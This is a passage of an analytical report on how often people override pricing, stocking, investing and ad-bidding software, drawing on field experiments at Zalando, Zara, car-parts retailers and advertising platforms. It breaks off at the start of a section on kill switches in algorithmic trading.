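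Participants in this experiment overrode the robot far more often than Vanguard clients quit. In the last week, 56% of participants with an automatic robot visited the website, and over the whole experiment roughly a third of visitors came to change the robot's allocation. If that proportion held in the last week, about 19% of participants overrode the robot that week. They received weekly reminders and could overrule one allocation without losing the service, whereas a Vanguard client who disliked a trade had to leave. People will probably override a mandate much more often when they can make small, reversible changes, even if they are no more dissatisfied with it.

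Many of the overrides were mistakes. In about 10% of weeks, participants overruled the robot and chose a portfolio that was worse, given their measured taste for risk, than the one they had carried over from the week before. On average, departures from the robot's plan cost the equivalent of £2.55 out of the initial £50. The study measured each person's taste for risk with a single choice between lotteries, so it may have counted some sensible corrections as mistakes.

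Asset D provides a cleaner test because nobody should have bought it, whatever their taste for risk. It turned £100 into £120 in two of the three outcomes and £36 in the third. A mix of the other assets, with 40% in the safe one and 30% in each of two risky ones, would have produced £123 in the first two outcomes and £42 in the third. Participants with the automatic robot still put about 5% of their money in D, and one wrote that it was "clearly the most attractive of the choices". People who invested without help put in 14%, so the robot prevented most of these mistakes.

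### Whether investors respond to performance

Over a month or two, the investors in these studies seem to have reacted mostly to noise. They left after falls that would have hurt almost any portfolio, counted defaults without considering how many loans they had made, and overrode a robot because of a random draw. So a higher override rate after a bad month is weak evidence that owners are in control.

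The evidence is more encouraging over longer periods. Rossi and Utkus studied more than 80,000 people who joined the Vanguard service between January 2015 and December 2017. The clients least likely to quit were those with the most to gain, who had previously paid high fees, held few foreign investments or had volatile portfolios. The service improved all of these. This is consistent with clients roughly understanding what the software did for them, although contact with human advisors also reduced quitting.

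Even a careful investor would struggle to judge a robo-advisor by its returns. Suppose one service earns on average 1 percentage point a year less than a rival, and the gap has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points from year to year. The investor would need 64 years of results ((2 × 4 / 1)²) for the average gap to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. She would do better to check what she can see at once, such as the fees and whether the mix of assets still suits her plans. In the Vanguard service, for example, average fund costs fell from 0.19% to 0.09% a year after people joined, which a client could have confirmed in a few minutes.

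None of these studies covers what happens when the software deteriorates, which is the case that matters most for control. A market crash is a poor substitute, because the right response may be to do nothing. Researchers could test this case by adapting Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment, giving some participants a robot that takes far more risk than they want and the others a well-calibrated one. If people with the badly calibrated robot did not override it more often than the others did, their overrides would not be protecting them from bad software.

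## Do overrides correct mistakes? Field experiments on pricing and stocking

An owner who overrides software shows that she can change the result, but she may make it worse. A firm that lets software set prices or choose stock has given it something close to a spending mandate, because discounts reduce income and spare parts on a shelf tie up cash. Some retailers can find out how often overrides make results worse, because their systems record both what the algorithm chose and what an employee chose instead. Two of them randomly selected which choice took effect.

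### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm price most of its products. Every week the algorithm forecasts each product's sales in each country at 15 possible discounts between 0% and 70%, and picks one. Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market, can replace that discount, but only with a larger one. A second group of managers approves the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and checks only that the overall discount suits the country's targets.

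Zalando managers' overrides covered about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit, according to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and they ran two experiments in which the company ignored some of these overrides.

To limit the risk, the first experiment covered only overrides that looked likely to fail. The researchers predicted the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price, ranked the overrides by the difference, and kept the bottom half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando applied the managers' discounts to some groups of these products and blocked them for others, without telling the category managers. Blocking the discounts raised prices by about 30%. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit more than tripled.

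The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows how blocking changed profit on products with an override. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Overrides blocked | Change in profit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: predicted worst half | +237% | +178% to +295% |
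| Second experiment: all | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: predicted best half | −32% | −54% to −11% |
| Second experiment: predicted worst half | +10% | −9% to +30% |

The overrides that looked good in advance made money, and blocking all overrides brought no measurable gain. The effect on profit was also too small to distinguish from zero across Zalando's whole range, including the large majority of products that nobody had overridden.

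The worst half of overrides looks very harmful in the first experiment but only mildly harmful in the second. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two intervals are far apart. The overrides in the first experiment cut prices about twice as deeply, so blocking them had a larger effect. The 237% is also calculated from a small base, because the managers' prices lost money on one half of the products in that experiment and made money on the other, and the loss partly cancelled out the gain.

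Both experiments measured about two weeks of trading. A coat that fails to sell at full price in October may need a much deeper discount in January, so blocking a discount could look better over two weeks than over a season.

Huelden and colleagues suggest that some overrides failed because a category manager sets one discount for a product in every country, whereas the algorithm sets it country by country. The successful overrides may reflect managers' knowledge of fashion trends that did not yet show in the sales data. Managers could also exceed the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change, when they had good reason to.

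### Vetoing a stocking tool

Staff overrode the software far more often at an American car parts retailer. The company had built a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal from its stores, and its buyers rejected the tool's choices more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. In a 12-month trial of more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers in some stores and the tool in a random selection of others.

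Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. For products new to the market, however, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The average was negative because most car parts are mature or declining products, and the tool did better than the buyers on those.

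A new part has little sales history for a tool to use, but buyers could also learn about demand from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its replacement parts come through dealers, who buy them from manufacturers such as Bosch. These suppliers therefore see early demand that doesn't appear in a retailer's own records, and the buyers told the researchers that they often discussed this demand informally with suppliers.

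The profit figures give no evidence that the car parts buyers protected their company's money better than Zalando's managers did, even though the buyers' override rate was over 50% and the managers' was 7%.

The point at which people step in may matter too. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports another large experiment at a car parts chain. Staff could adjust the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which then worked out what to stock. Their adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average, with the largest gains for high-margin products, products with little sales history and products from large suppliers. A buyer who knows that demand will rise can plausibly contribute more by adjusting the forecast than by working out the right stock for hundreds of stores. But the two experiments differ in other ways,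 so they do not prove that correcting an input is better than vetoing an output.

### Overriding as often when the software is right

A profit figure shows whether overrides helped on balance, but not how many were mistaken. Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole estimated the share of mistakes for one product category at a car parts retailer, and described the results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. Managers overrode the stocking model in about 48% of decisions. In 38% of all decisions they overrode it when they probably shouldn't have, and in 10% they followed it when they could have improved on it. They were right in the other 53%.

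These figures are enough to fill in the rest, at least approximately. (They add up to 101% because of rounding.)

| | Managers overrode | Managers did not override |
|---|---|---|
| Model needed correcting | 10% | 10% |
| Model was right | 38% | 43% |

The model needed correcting in about 20% of decisions, and managers corrected half of those. They also overrode about 47% of the decisions it had got right, so nearly four in five of their overrides were mistakes. Because managers intervened almost as often when the model was right as when it was wrong, an outsider could learn almost nothing about the model's errors from an override rate like this.

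The calculation is rough, since the 38% may include a few cases where the model was wrong but the manager changed the order in the wrong direction. Managers also showed some skill. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new product than for a five-year-old one, and 5.71% higher where demand was volatile, and in both cases their judgement improved stocking decisions. But these differences are small, which suggests that managers intervened much too widely.

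### Habit and overload at Zara

From 2010, the Spanish fashion chain Zara rolled out a system that recommended a price each week for products in its clearance sales. The manager responsible for each country could accept the recommendation or choose another price. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries, where a separate company ran them.

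Zara had expected managers to follow the system's advice more often, because their pay rose with the revenue they generated and a pilot in two countries had increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute much of the disagreement to an old rule of thumb. Before the system was introduced, managers usually cut a price when the remaining stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The new system was designed to increase revenue, which sometimes means holding a price and leaving some clothes unsold. Managers departed from its advice more often when stock was selling slowly, which is consistent with the old rule. The median recommendation was no price cut, while the managers' median decision was a cut of about 20%.

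A heavier workload had opposite effects on the two groups. Zara's pricing staff grouped clothes into price categories, and each category needed a decision every week. With each extra category in a product group, own-store managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation, often to merge categories and have fewer prices to set. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to depart from it, perhaps because they were glad to hand over the work, although this result is statistically weaker. An overloaded owner may therefore override the software more or less often than before, even if its choices haven't changed.

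Zara then tried to show managers the system's objective by adding a revenue score to their screens in 2011, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year beside it. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 points relative to own-store countries. The score seems to have meant little to managers until they could compare it with an earlier one.

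This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because Zara changed every manager's screen at once and the own-store managers had helped design the changes. Franchise managers who had followed the system least increased their adherence by 15 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by about 5. Some movement of this kind would be likely even without the new screen, since people with unusually low or high figures one year tend to be closer to average the next. The study shows that many overrides followed an old habit, but not how many lost money, because it did not measure what each override earned.

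### How overrides change what an algorithm learns

This section has so far treated the algorithm as fixed, but many pricing algorithms learn from the sales that follow each price. Overriding one of these changes both today's price and the data used to set later prices. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises work on this problem by Maxime Cohen, Liting Chen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang.

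A made-up example shows how overrides can bias an algorithm's estimates. In a cold week, a shop sells 100 coats at €100 or 140 at €80. In a warm week, it sells 50 at €100 or 70 at €80. A 20% discount therefore raises sales by 40% in any weather. The algorithm always recommends €100, and the manager overrides it to €80 in warm weeks only. The records therefore contain only weeks with 100 sales at €100 and weeks with 70 at €80. An algorithm that has no data on the weather will estimate that the discount *reduces* sales by 30%. It will then keep recommending €100, and the manager will have to keep overriding it.

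Zalando's newer forecasting model cannot predict lower demand at a higher discount (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026, *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*). In the coat example, such a rule would exclude the absurd estimate, but the model could still wrongly estimate that discounts have no effect on demand.

Overrides can also improve the data. If the shop had only ever charged €100, its records would not show what happens at €80, but a manager could add that information by trying the lower price in both kinds of week. Cohen and his co-authors find that a combination of human and algorithm can beat either alone, as long as the human's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to add information and is not too biased. Early overrides are valuable mainly because the algorithm can use what it learns from them in many later decisions, while later overrides are most valuable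 when they correct an error.

This makes it harder to judge overrides one at a time. An early override that loses €50 may be worth making if it improves the next thousand prices, and a profitable one can leave misleading data behind. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) raises another problem for holiday lets. When a property manager overrides the recommended price and a guest books, it is unclear whether the booking should count for or against the algorithm. The paper proves that an algorithm can start learning from old price records without special corrections if the manager's pattern of approval stays the same over time. That condition would not hold for an owner who checks every decision in the first month and hardly any in the sixth.

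If learning goes well, the override rate should fall because the software needs less correction. But the rate would also fall if the software learned to copy the manager's bad habits, since she would then see nothing to object to. A company could distinguish these explanations by ignoring a small random share of overrides, as Zalando did, and comparing the results.

### Should owners override less?

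The evidence is mixed on whether people should override less. Overrides led to a loss on average at the car parts retailer, many overrides in the FM magazine study were needless, and lenders who kept adjusting their robo-advisor earned lower returns. But Zalando gained nothing measurable when it blocked every override, and adjustments to forecasts raised profit. Better advice would be to override when one knows something relevant that the software does not.

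People find it hard to judge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people tended to mix their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had useful private information. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100, a manager expects 200, and she always settles on 150. That is probably too low if she has heard about a festival that the algorithm has no data on, but it is too high if she merely feels optimistic. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from it. A shopping agent could likewise list what it compared, such as price and delivery time, so that its owner would notice it had not considered whether the sofa would fit up her stairs.

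Huelden and colleagues favour a firmer remedy, in which the company predicts which overrides will fail and blocks them. That is reasonable for Zalando, because the firm owns the money, chose the filter and can remove it. In a consumer's shopping agent, the same filter would let the software make the final decision instead of its owner. A person who can overrule software only when it predicts that she is right cannot really overrule it, so control has to include the right to make bad decisions.

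A person who overrides an algorithm may also have reasons that it doesn't measure. Profit is a fair measure for a retailer, but households have no equivalent. According to an article from Simon Business School, a pricing algorithm cannot measure what an Airbnb host's time is worth to her. She may turn down a profitable one-night booking because she wants her Sunday free, and a researcher with only the booking records would count that as a costly mistake. The tracking condition for meaningful human control requires a system to respond to a person's reasons, whether or not those reasons are profitable.

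This defence has limits. Zara's managers were paid for revenue and had no obvious private reason to prefer an empty stockroom, so many of their overrides look like habit. A company can reduce such errors without taking the decision away from its staff. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) modelled each salesperson's pricing at a company that sold aluminium to other businesses, and showed them the model's price. Profit rose because the model applied the salespeople's policies more consistently than they did, even though it lacked their private information. An agent could likewise remind its owner that she rejected a similar purchase last month, and leave the choice to her.

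### Whose wishes does an employee's override express?

Everyone who overrode software in these retail studies was acting for a business, usually with someone else's money. Their overrides show that some human could change the outcome, but the owner might have preferred the software's choice. In the first Zalando experiment, the company exercised its control by blocking its own managers' overrides without their knowledge. Counting only the managers' overrides would have shown less human intervention during the experiment, although the firm was supervising its prices more closely than usual.

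Employees may also respond to pressure from others. The car parts retailer in the FM magazine study supplied both its own stores and independent ones. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both, but they reduced the recommended stock in 37% of overrides for independent stores, compared with 7% for company stores. Independent store owners were more careful with their cash and regarded the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. By the researchers' measure, giving in to the owners made the stocking decisions worse, because many of the parts managers cut would probably have sold.

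But the independent stores' concern about cash suggests that they paid for their own stock. If they did, following the model's recommendations would have meant spending the store owners' own money, and an override that counted as a mistake for the retailer may have been what the store owner wanted.

Managers of sales campaigns at Zalando now exercise much of their control by setting the goal that a discount system pursues. Birr and colleagues describe how the system chooses each discount to maximise long-term profit + *α* × revenue during the sale, where staff choose *α*. Suppose a 20% discount on a jacket would bring €1,000 of long-term profit and €2,000 of revenue, and a 40% discount would bring €900 and €2,400. The deeper discount gives up €100 of profit for €400 more revenue, so the system picks it only if *α* is above 0.25. Staff can compare forecast results for several values of *α*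 before choosing one.

In 23 tests during 2023 and 2024, this system earned about 6% more profit than the earlier mixture of algorithmic and manual pricing, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 11%. The system also used new forecasts, so the gain did not come only from replacing manual changes. A manager who sets *α* once for a whole campaign can change thousands of prices without overriding any of them, and the company can check that one setting against its priorities far more easily than thousands of separate discounts.

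## Can owners still reach the controls? Automated bidding in advertising

Zalando owned both the money and the pricing software, so it could decide when to let its staff overrule the algorithm. A firm that advertises on Google or Meta spends its own money through software that the platform owns, and the platform decides which settings the firm can change. If advertisers rarely override this software, they may be content or inattentive, or the control they would have used may no longer exist.

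### How a goal becomes a bid

When someone searches Google for running shoes, an auction decides which advertisements appear. A shoe shop bidding by hand chooses the most it will pay for a click on each keyword. With Target CPA (cost per action), the shop instead states the average amount it wants to pay for a sale. The software then bids in every auction based on the target and the likelihood of a sale, according to Google's *About Target CPA bidding*.

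Suppose the target is $40 per sale and the software predicts a 2.5% chance that a click will lead to a sale. The shop will need about 40 clicks per sale, so it can bid about $1.00 for each ($40 × 0.025). A click from a shopper with a 5% chance of buying is worth a bid of $2.00. If the shop lowers its target to $30, these bids fall to $0.75 and $1.50. Google's Tal Akabas says that bids on steady campaigns do scale in proportion to a new target (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period*).

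Actual bids can differ from this because the winner often pays less than it bid, and because the budget matters too. Google researchers Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, derive the best bid for an advertiser who wants as many sales as possible, in an auction where nobody gains by misstating what a click is worth:

bid = *v* × (1 + *T*·*α*ₜ) / (*α*ₜ + *α*ᵦ)

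Here *v* is the predicted chance of a sale and *T* is the target. *α*ₜ is the extra sales that one more dollar of leeway under the target would bring, and *α*ᵦ is the same for the budget. If the budget is ample, *α*ᵦ is zero and the bid becomes *v* × (*T* + 1/*α*ₜ), which is somewhat more than $1.00 in the example. If the budget runs out before the average cost reaches the target, *α*ₜ is zero and the target drops out of the formula.

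The advertiser sets the goal and the budget, and the software sets the bid. Changing the goal overrides less of what the software decides than a veto does, but lowering the target from $40 to $30 cuts every bid by a quarter.

### Which controls disappeared, and which came back

In Search Ads 360, Google's tool for managing campaigns on several search engines, advertisers can override a maximum bid for 24 hours if the software updates bids periodically during the day. They cannot override it when auction-time bidding is on, because the software then calculates a new bid for each auction.

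Google also retired Enhanced CPC (cost per click), a compromise between the two systems in which an advertiser chose a bid and Google adjusted it according to the likelihood of a sale. New campaigns lost this option in October 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Saying Goodbye To Enhanced CPC In March 2025* (2024). It ended for existing search and display campaigns in the week of 31 March 2025, and those whose owners had not chosen a replacement went back to manual bidding (Google's *Enhanced CPC (ECPC)*). An analyst counting manual campaigns that spring could have mistaken advertisers who had done nothing for advertisers who had rejected automation.

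The table shows the main controls in late 2026.

| Control | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Kept | Kept |
| Target cost or return | Kept, but works differently since August 2026 | Kept |
| Limit on individual bids | Only when campaigns use a shared ("portfolio") strategy, and only in search auctions | Kept |
| Where advertisements appear | Partly restored in October 2026 | Narrowed since 2025 |
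| Who sees them | Manual language targeting removed from search in September 2026 | Detailed exclusions removed in January 2025 |

Some of the controls that remain on Google now work differently. Under Target CPA, an advertiser who raises mobile bids by 40% instead raises the target cost per action on phones, for example from $10 to $14. Lowering mobile bids by 100% stops the advertisements from appearing on phones. The software ignores adjustments for anything except device type, and Google recommends against limits on individual bids because they restrict its optimisation.

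Meta has merged its manual and automated campaigns into one set-up process. According to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a campaign counts as Advantage+, the company's automated product, only if the software controls the placements, the audience and the division of the budget. Advertisers who exclude placements can still run a campaign, but it loses that status. They can also set a cost cap, a bid cap or a minimum return. *Upcoming ASC and AAC MAPI deprecation, Migration Options to Advantage+* (Patel, 2025) describes the current default for campaigns as an "automation-first setup".

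Meta has also removed a simple setting that capped the share of a budget spent on existing customers. Advertisers can still get the same result, but it takes more effort. They must now supply a list of those customers, create one group of ads for them and another that excludes them, and limit spending on the first.

In October 2025 Meta began allowing up to 5% of the budget in sales and leads campaigns to go to each placement an advertiser had excluded, unless the advertiser opted out, according to PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%*. An advertiser who excluded six placements and overlooked the opt-out could therefore spend up to 30% of the budget on them.

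In August 2026 a marketing practitioner reported that the placement control was disappearing from some accounts, although he had not seen this himself and Meta's help pages still described the control. The suggested substitute can reduce a bid by at most 90%, so a $1.00 bid would fall to 10 cents and still win some auctions. It therefore doesn't work for a firm that must stay off a placement for legal reasons.

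In January 2026, Google made manual bidding easier to find, having previously kept it under a heading marked "not recommended" (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Manual CPC Bid Selection Streamlined* (2026)). But in September it stopped letting advertisers choose the language of the people who see their search advertisements, and began matching languages automatically (Google's *Feature deprecations and unversioned changes*).

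In October Google added channel controls to campaigns including Performance Max, which spreads one budget across search, YouTube, Gmail and other services. Advertisers can now prioritise some channels and limit the others to a percentage of the daily budget. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads lets PMax advertisers set Search partner spend to 0%*, notes that Google describes the limit as "best effort", although its advertising liaison, Ginny Marvin, says advertisers can set spending on partner search sites to zero. The settings still group the main Google channels together, so advertisers cannot use them to favour search over YouTube.

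### The same target with a new meaning

On 17 August 2026, Google changed how cost-per-sale targets work in campaigns that run out of budget. Previously, such a campaign could pay much less per sale than its target. According to Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies*, a campaign with a $10 target that had been paying $5 would now move closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. At $10 a sale, a budget of $100 a day would buy 10 sales instead of 20.

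Google left every advertiser's target unchanged. It notified advertisers and, from July, offered a tool that showed each campaign's recent cost and could set it as the new target with one click. Google said in its *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* that it made the change because results used to fluctuate when advertisers raised their budgets. Under the new system, the budget would limit spending and the target would set the cost of each sale.

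That is a clearer division, but some advertisers had used the old one on purpose. Bharadwaj, in *Google’s August 17 Bidding Change*, quotes a freelance manager who set loose targets so that the software could explore, and who called the change "self serving". Another advertiser had set a $50 target as an upper limit while paying an average of $35. Marvin told him that the campaign would now move towards $50.

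The bidding formula supports the old behaviour for an advertiser who wants the most sales from a fixed budget. When the budget is a tighter limit than the target, the target no longer affects the bid, and the software should look for cheaper sales. Google suggests that these advertisers switch to Maximize Conversions, which spends the whole budget without a target. But an advertiser who missed the notice kept the same setting and could get worse results.

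Amsive's *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026) used data from dozens of advertisers to compare the first week of Google's bidding change with the average of the previous three weeks. Search clicks cost 4% more and the share leading to a sale or other goal fell by 15%, so the cost per sale or other goal rose by 21%. Amsive, which sells advertising management, presents these as early observations rather than proof of cause. Costs also rose in campaigns that had not run out of budget. Google had said bidding in those campaigns would not change, so something else probably contributed to the increase. Google did not finish introducing the change until 27 August, according to Schwartz's *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (2026).

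This episode also shows why counting changed settings can mislead. An advertiser who lowered the target from $10 to $5 did so to keep the same results, while one who left it at $10 got different results, perhaps without knowing it.

### How often do advertisers intervene?

No advertising platform appears to publish an override rate. Google and Meta also do not seem to publish how many advertisers use bid caps or seasonality adjustments, reject automatic recommendations, or return to manual campaigns.

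Advertising platforms do publish figures on adoption. More than 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding in early 2021, according to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*. PPC Land reports that Meta's Advantage+ products were bringing in more than $75 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026, nearly a third of the company's advertising revenue at that quarter's pace. These figures show how much advertisers delegate, but they don't distinguish an advertiser who adjusts the target every morning from one who can no longer log in.

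The best available evidence on intervention comes from a week-long experiment on Facebook and Instagram in April 2022. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 700,000 American campaigns run by over 200,000 advertisers. The median campaign had been updated only three times since it was set up. Four of the researchers worked for Meta and owned its shares, and the others were paid for parts of their work under a contract with the company.

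Tadelis and colleagues counted all the changes made in one session as a single update and included changes as trivial as renaming a campaign, so their figure of three updates per campaign is not an override rate. Campaigns also varied in age, so an old one with three updates may have received far less attention than a new one with the same number. Still, the figure suggests that many advertisers rarely change a campaign once it is running.

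Google could learn much more from the August 2026 change. It knows which advertisers received a notice, which opened the tool, and whether they kept the old target, accepted the suggested one or entered their own. Like a replacement payment card, the notice gave advertisers a reason to reconsider an arrangement they might otherwise have left alone. The figures would be more informative if Google also asked those who did nothing whether they had understood the consequences.

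### Do advertisers gain by intervening?

A seasonality adjustment is one of the clearest remaining ways to contradict the bidding software. An advertiser enters the temporary change it expects in the share of clicks that lead to sales, and the software adjusts its bids to match. If the advertiser predicts a 50% rise and the real rise is 40%, bids will be about 7% too high (1.5 / 1.4).

Optmyzr, which sells ad management software, examined up to 6,000 advertisers around Black Friday and Cyber Monday from 2022 to 2024. According to Search Engine Land's *Study*, the automated bidder detected the seasonal rise without help. Click prices rose about twice as much for advertisers who made adjustments as for those who didn't. Their return on each advertising dollar fell by double-digit percentages, although their revenue grew faster.

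| Year | Revenue growth with an adjustment | Revenue growth without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50.5% | 25.0% |
| 2023 | 52.8% | 30.3% |
| 2024 | 39.9% | 33.8% |

A lower return does not necessarily mean a lower profit. Suppose a shop spends $10,000 on advertising to sell $50,000 of goods. At the 2022 growth rates, it would sell $62,500 without an adjustment and $75,250 with one. If the return held steady in the first case and fell by 15% in the second, the extra $12,750 of sales would require about $5,200 of extra advertising. The extra advertising would increase profit if the shop made a gross profit of more than about 41 cents on each dollar of sales.

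The advertisers who made adjustments may also have offered bigger discounts or cared more about growth, so the comparison does not show what effect the adjustments had. Search Engine Land recommends adjustments for events Google cannot foresee, such as a sale announced only by email. This matches the evidence from retail pricing, where overrides were most useful when staff knew something the software did not. Optmyzr also has a commercial reason to favour the alerts and other safeguards that the article recommends over manual adjustments.

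Haus, a company that sells advertising measurement, analysed 640 tests from an 18-month period to see whether Meta's automation, Advantage+, beats manual management. Most tests compared sales in regions where a client's advertisements ran with sales in regions where they did not. According to AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)*, Advantage+ beat manual campaigns in only 42% of tests. It produced 12% less extra revenue per dollar and spent 18% less a day.

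Olivia Kory of Haus warned against concluding that automation doesn't work, and noted that the results did not cover recent improvements to Meta's system. She advised each firm to run its own tests, a service Haus sells. Haus's clients spent an average of more than $1 million a month on Meta, so they probably had more skilled staff than a typical small business. Still, the results suggest that an advertiser who refuses automation is not necessarily making a mistake.

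Meta reports that automatic placement lowered the cost per action by 11.7% in its own experiment, but PPC Land notes that the company has not published the sample size or how the manual group chose its placements. The two findings could both be right, because the cost per action can include sales that would have happened without the advertising. Suppose $4,000 of advertising leads to 100 recorded sales, but 40 of those customers would have bought anyway. The platform reports $40 per sale, while each extra sale costs about $67. Kory suggested that Meta's software may be so good at finding likely buyers that it reaches people who had already decided to buy. But she also said that counting only clicks understates Meta's effect by about 15% on average, so the error does not always favour the platform.

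Tadelis and colleagues found that returns rose with a campaign's age only among campaigns with more updates than the median. If the software alone had been improving, returns should have risen in campaigns with fewer updates too. Campaigns that let Meta expand their audience automatically also had lower returns than those that did not. Neither comparison was randomized, and firms that update campaigns often may be better run, but together the results count against the idea that leaving the software alone is always best.

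### Fewer levers or better ones?

Control has arguably moved to a better place, since nobody can sensibly review bids one by one. Google gives the example of a mortgage lender whose phone users are 20% less likely than computer users to become customers, so it cuts phone bids by 20%. The cut is a mistake in the mornings, when people research loans on their phones before work. Software can adjust for the device, the time and many other signals together, leaving the lender to decide what a customer is worth.

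Many advertisers seem to accept this exchange. Salminen, Jansen and Mustak (2022), in *How Feature Changes of a Dominant Ad Platform Shape Advertisers’ Human Agency*, surveyed 193 people with experience of Google's advertising platform. Respondents cared most about controlling who sees their advertisements, followed by the budget, and least about setting keyword bids and choosing which of their advertisements to show. One respondent wanted control over "the top settings" but thought Google should handle smaller details such as bids.

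As with Zalando's campaign goals, one setting can replace many separate changes. An advertiser who used to change 200 keyword bids a month may now change one target twice. Interventions would fall by 99%, but the advertiser would have lost less control than that.

However, a better goal cannot replace every lost control. A bank that must keep its advertisements off certain sites, or a charity that does not want to appear beside violent videos, needs an exclusion that works every time. The survey is also less reassuring than it first seems, because platforms have since removed or weakened several controls over audiences and placements, and respondents cared most about the audience.

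Salminen and colleagues also classified 362 news articles about changes to Google's platform between 2015 and 2020 by whether each change expanded or reduced advertisers' choices.

| Year | Expanded choice | Reduced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 83.6% | 6.6% |
| 2016 | 76.7% | 12.8% |
| 2017 | 62.1% | 27.3% |
| 2018 | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| 2019 | 66.0% | 17.0% |
| 2020 | 32.4% | 35.1% |

Over the whole period, about three times as many articles reported expanded choice as reduced choice, but the share reporting reduced choice grew. The figures give every article equal weight, so one about faster reports counts as much as one about advertisers losing control over which searches trigger an ad. Only 37 of the articles are from 2020. The figures are therefore better evidence of this shift in coverage than of how much control advertisers had left.

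Google's new channel limits can serve as a test, much like adding a simple cancel button. If many advertisers quickly restrict channels they previously had to accept, then they didn't do so earlier partly because they lacked the control. If few do, the result will be harder to interpret, especially since some advertisers may doubt that a "best effort" limit will work. Google could help by publishing how many advertisers open the settings as well as how many change them.

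### When the seller bids for the buyer

Advertisers want to pay little for each sale, but Google earns more when they pay more. Google also runs the auction and supplies the software that bids in it. Salminen and colleagues describe this as a principal–agent problem, in which someone delegates work to an agent who has different aims and knows more about what happened. An advertiser can see the average cost of a sale but cannot easily check whether a lower bid would have won the same click.

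In Aggarwal and colleagues' model, the platform's income depends on the budgets and target costs that advertisers still set. If every advertiser reaches either its budget or its target, the platform collects from each the smaller of its budget and its number of sales multiplied by its target cost per sale. A shop with a $5,000 daily budget and a $40 target that makes 100 sales a day pays $4,000. If it raises the target to $45 and still makes 100 sales, it pays $4,500. The platform therefore gains when advertisers enter generous figures, even if its software follows their instructions exactly.

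The August 2026 change had a less direct effect on this income. Google pointed out that a campaign already spending its whole budget could not spend more. But an advertiser whose $100 now bought 10 sales instead of 20 would need to double the budget to get the lost sales back. In its guidance, Google suggested lowering the target as one option, and also encouraged advertisers to raise their budgets and apply its budget recommendations.

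This does not show that Google's bidder works against its customers. Advertisers who lose money may leave, so a platform that wants to keep their business for years has reason to serve them well. Google also lets some display advertisers pay only when a sale or other goal occurs, so it bears the loss if it buys worthless clicks. Most respondents to Salminen and colleagues' survey viewed Google's recommendations favourably.

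However, the threat of leaving protects attentive advertisers better than inattentive ones. Tadelis and colleagues checked which advertisers were still active eight months after their experiment. Among those who updated their campaigns often or collected detailed data, the ones with better returns were more likely to continue. Among those who did neither, returns had no detectable effect on whether they continued. These advertisers were also the most likely to stop, but apparently not because the advertisements had worked badly, so Meta could have learned little about its service from their departures.

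An advertiser could reduce the conflict by using bidding software from a company that does not sell the ad space. But Google's own bidder uses information that is not available for manual bid adjustments, such as the browser and the exact words of a search. A firm that avoids the seller's software may therefore have to bid with less information.

Advertisers also need a reliable record of who changed what. According to Salminen and colleagues, Google began applying some recommendations automatically in 2020 without listing them in the account's change history. An advertiser relying on that history could have missed the changes, and a researcher using it to measure overrides would not have known there was anything to override.

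## Can a stop come in time? Kill switches in algorithmic trading

An advertiser can stop Google's bidding software only with the controls that Google provides. Investment firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union and Britain have more control, because the law requires them to be able to cancel their orders immediately. But the spending mandates they give their software are also unusually dangerous, because the software can commit billions of dollars within minutes.

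### From order limits to kill switches

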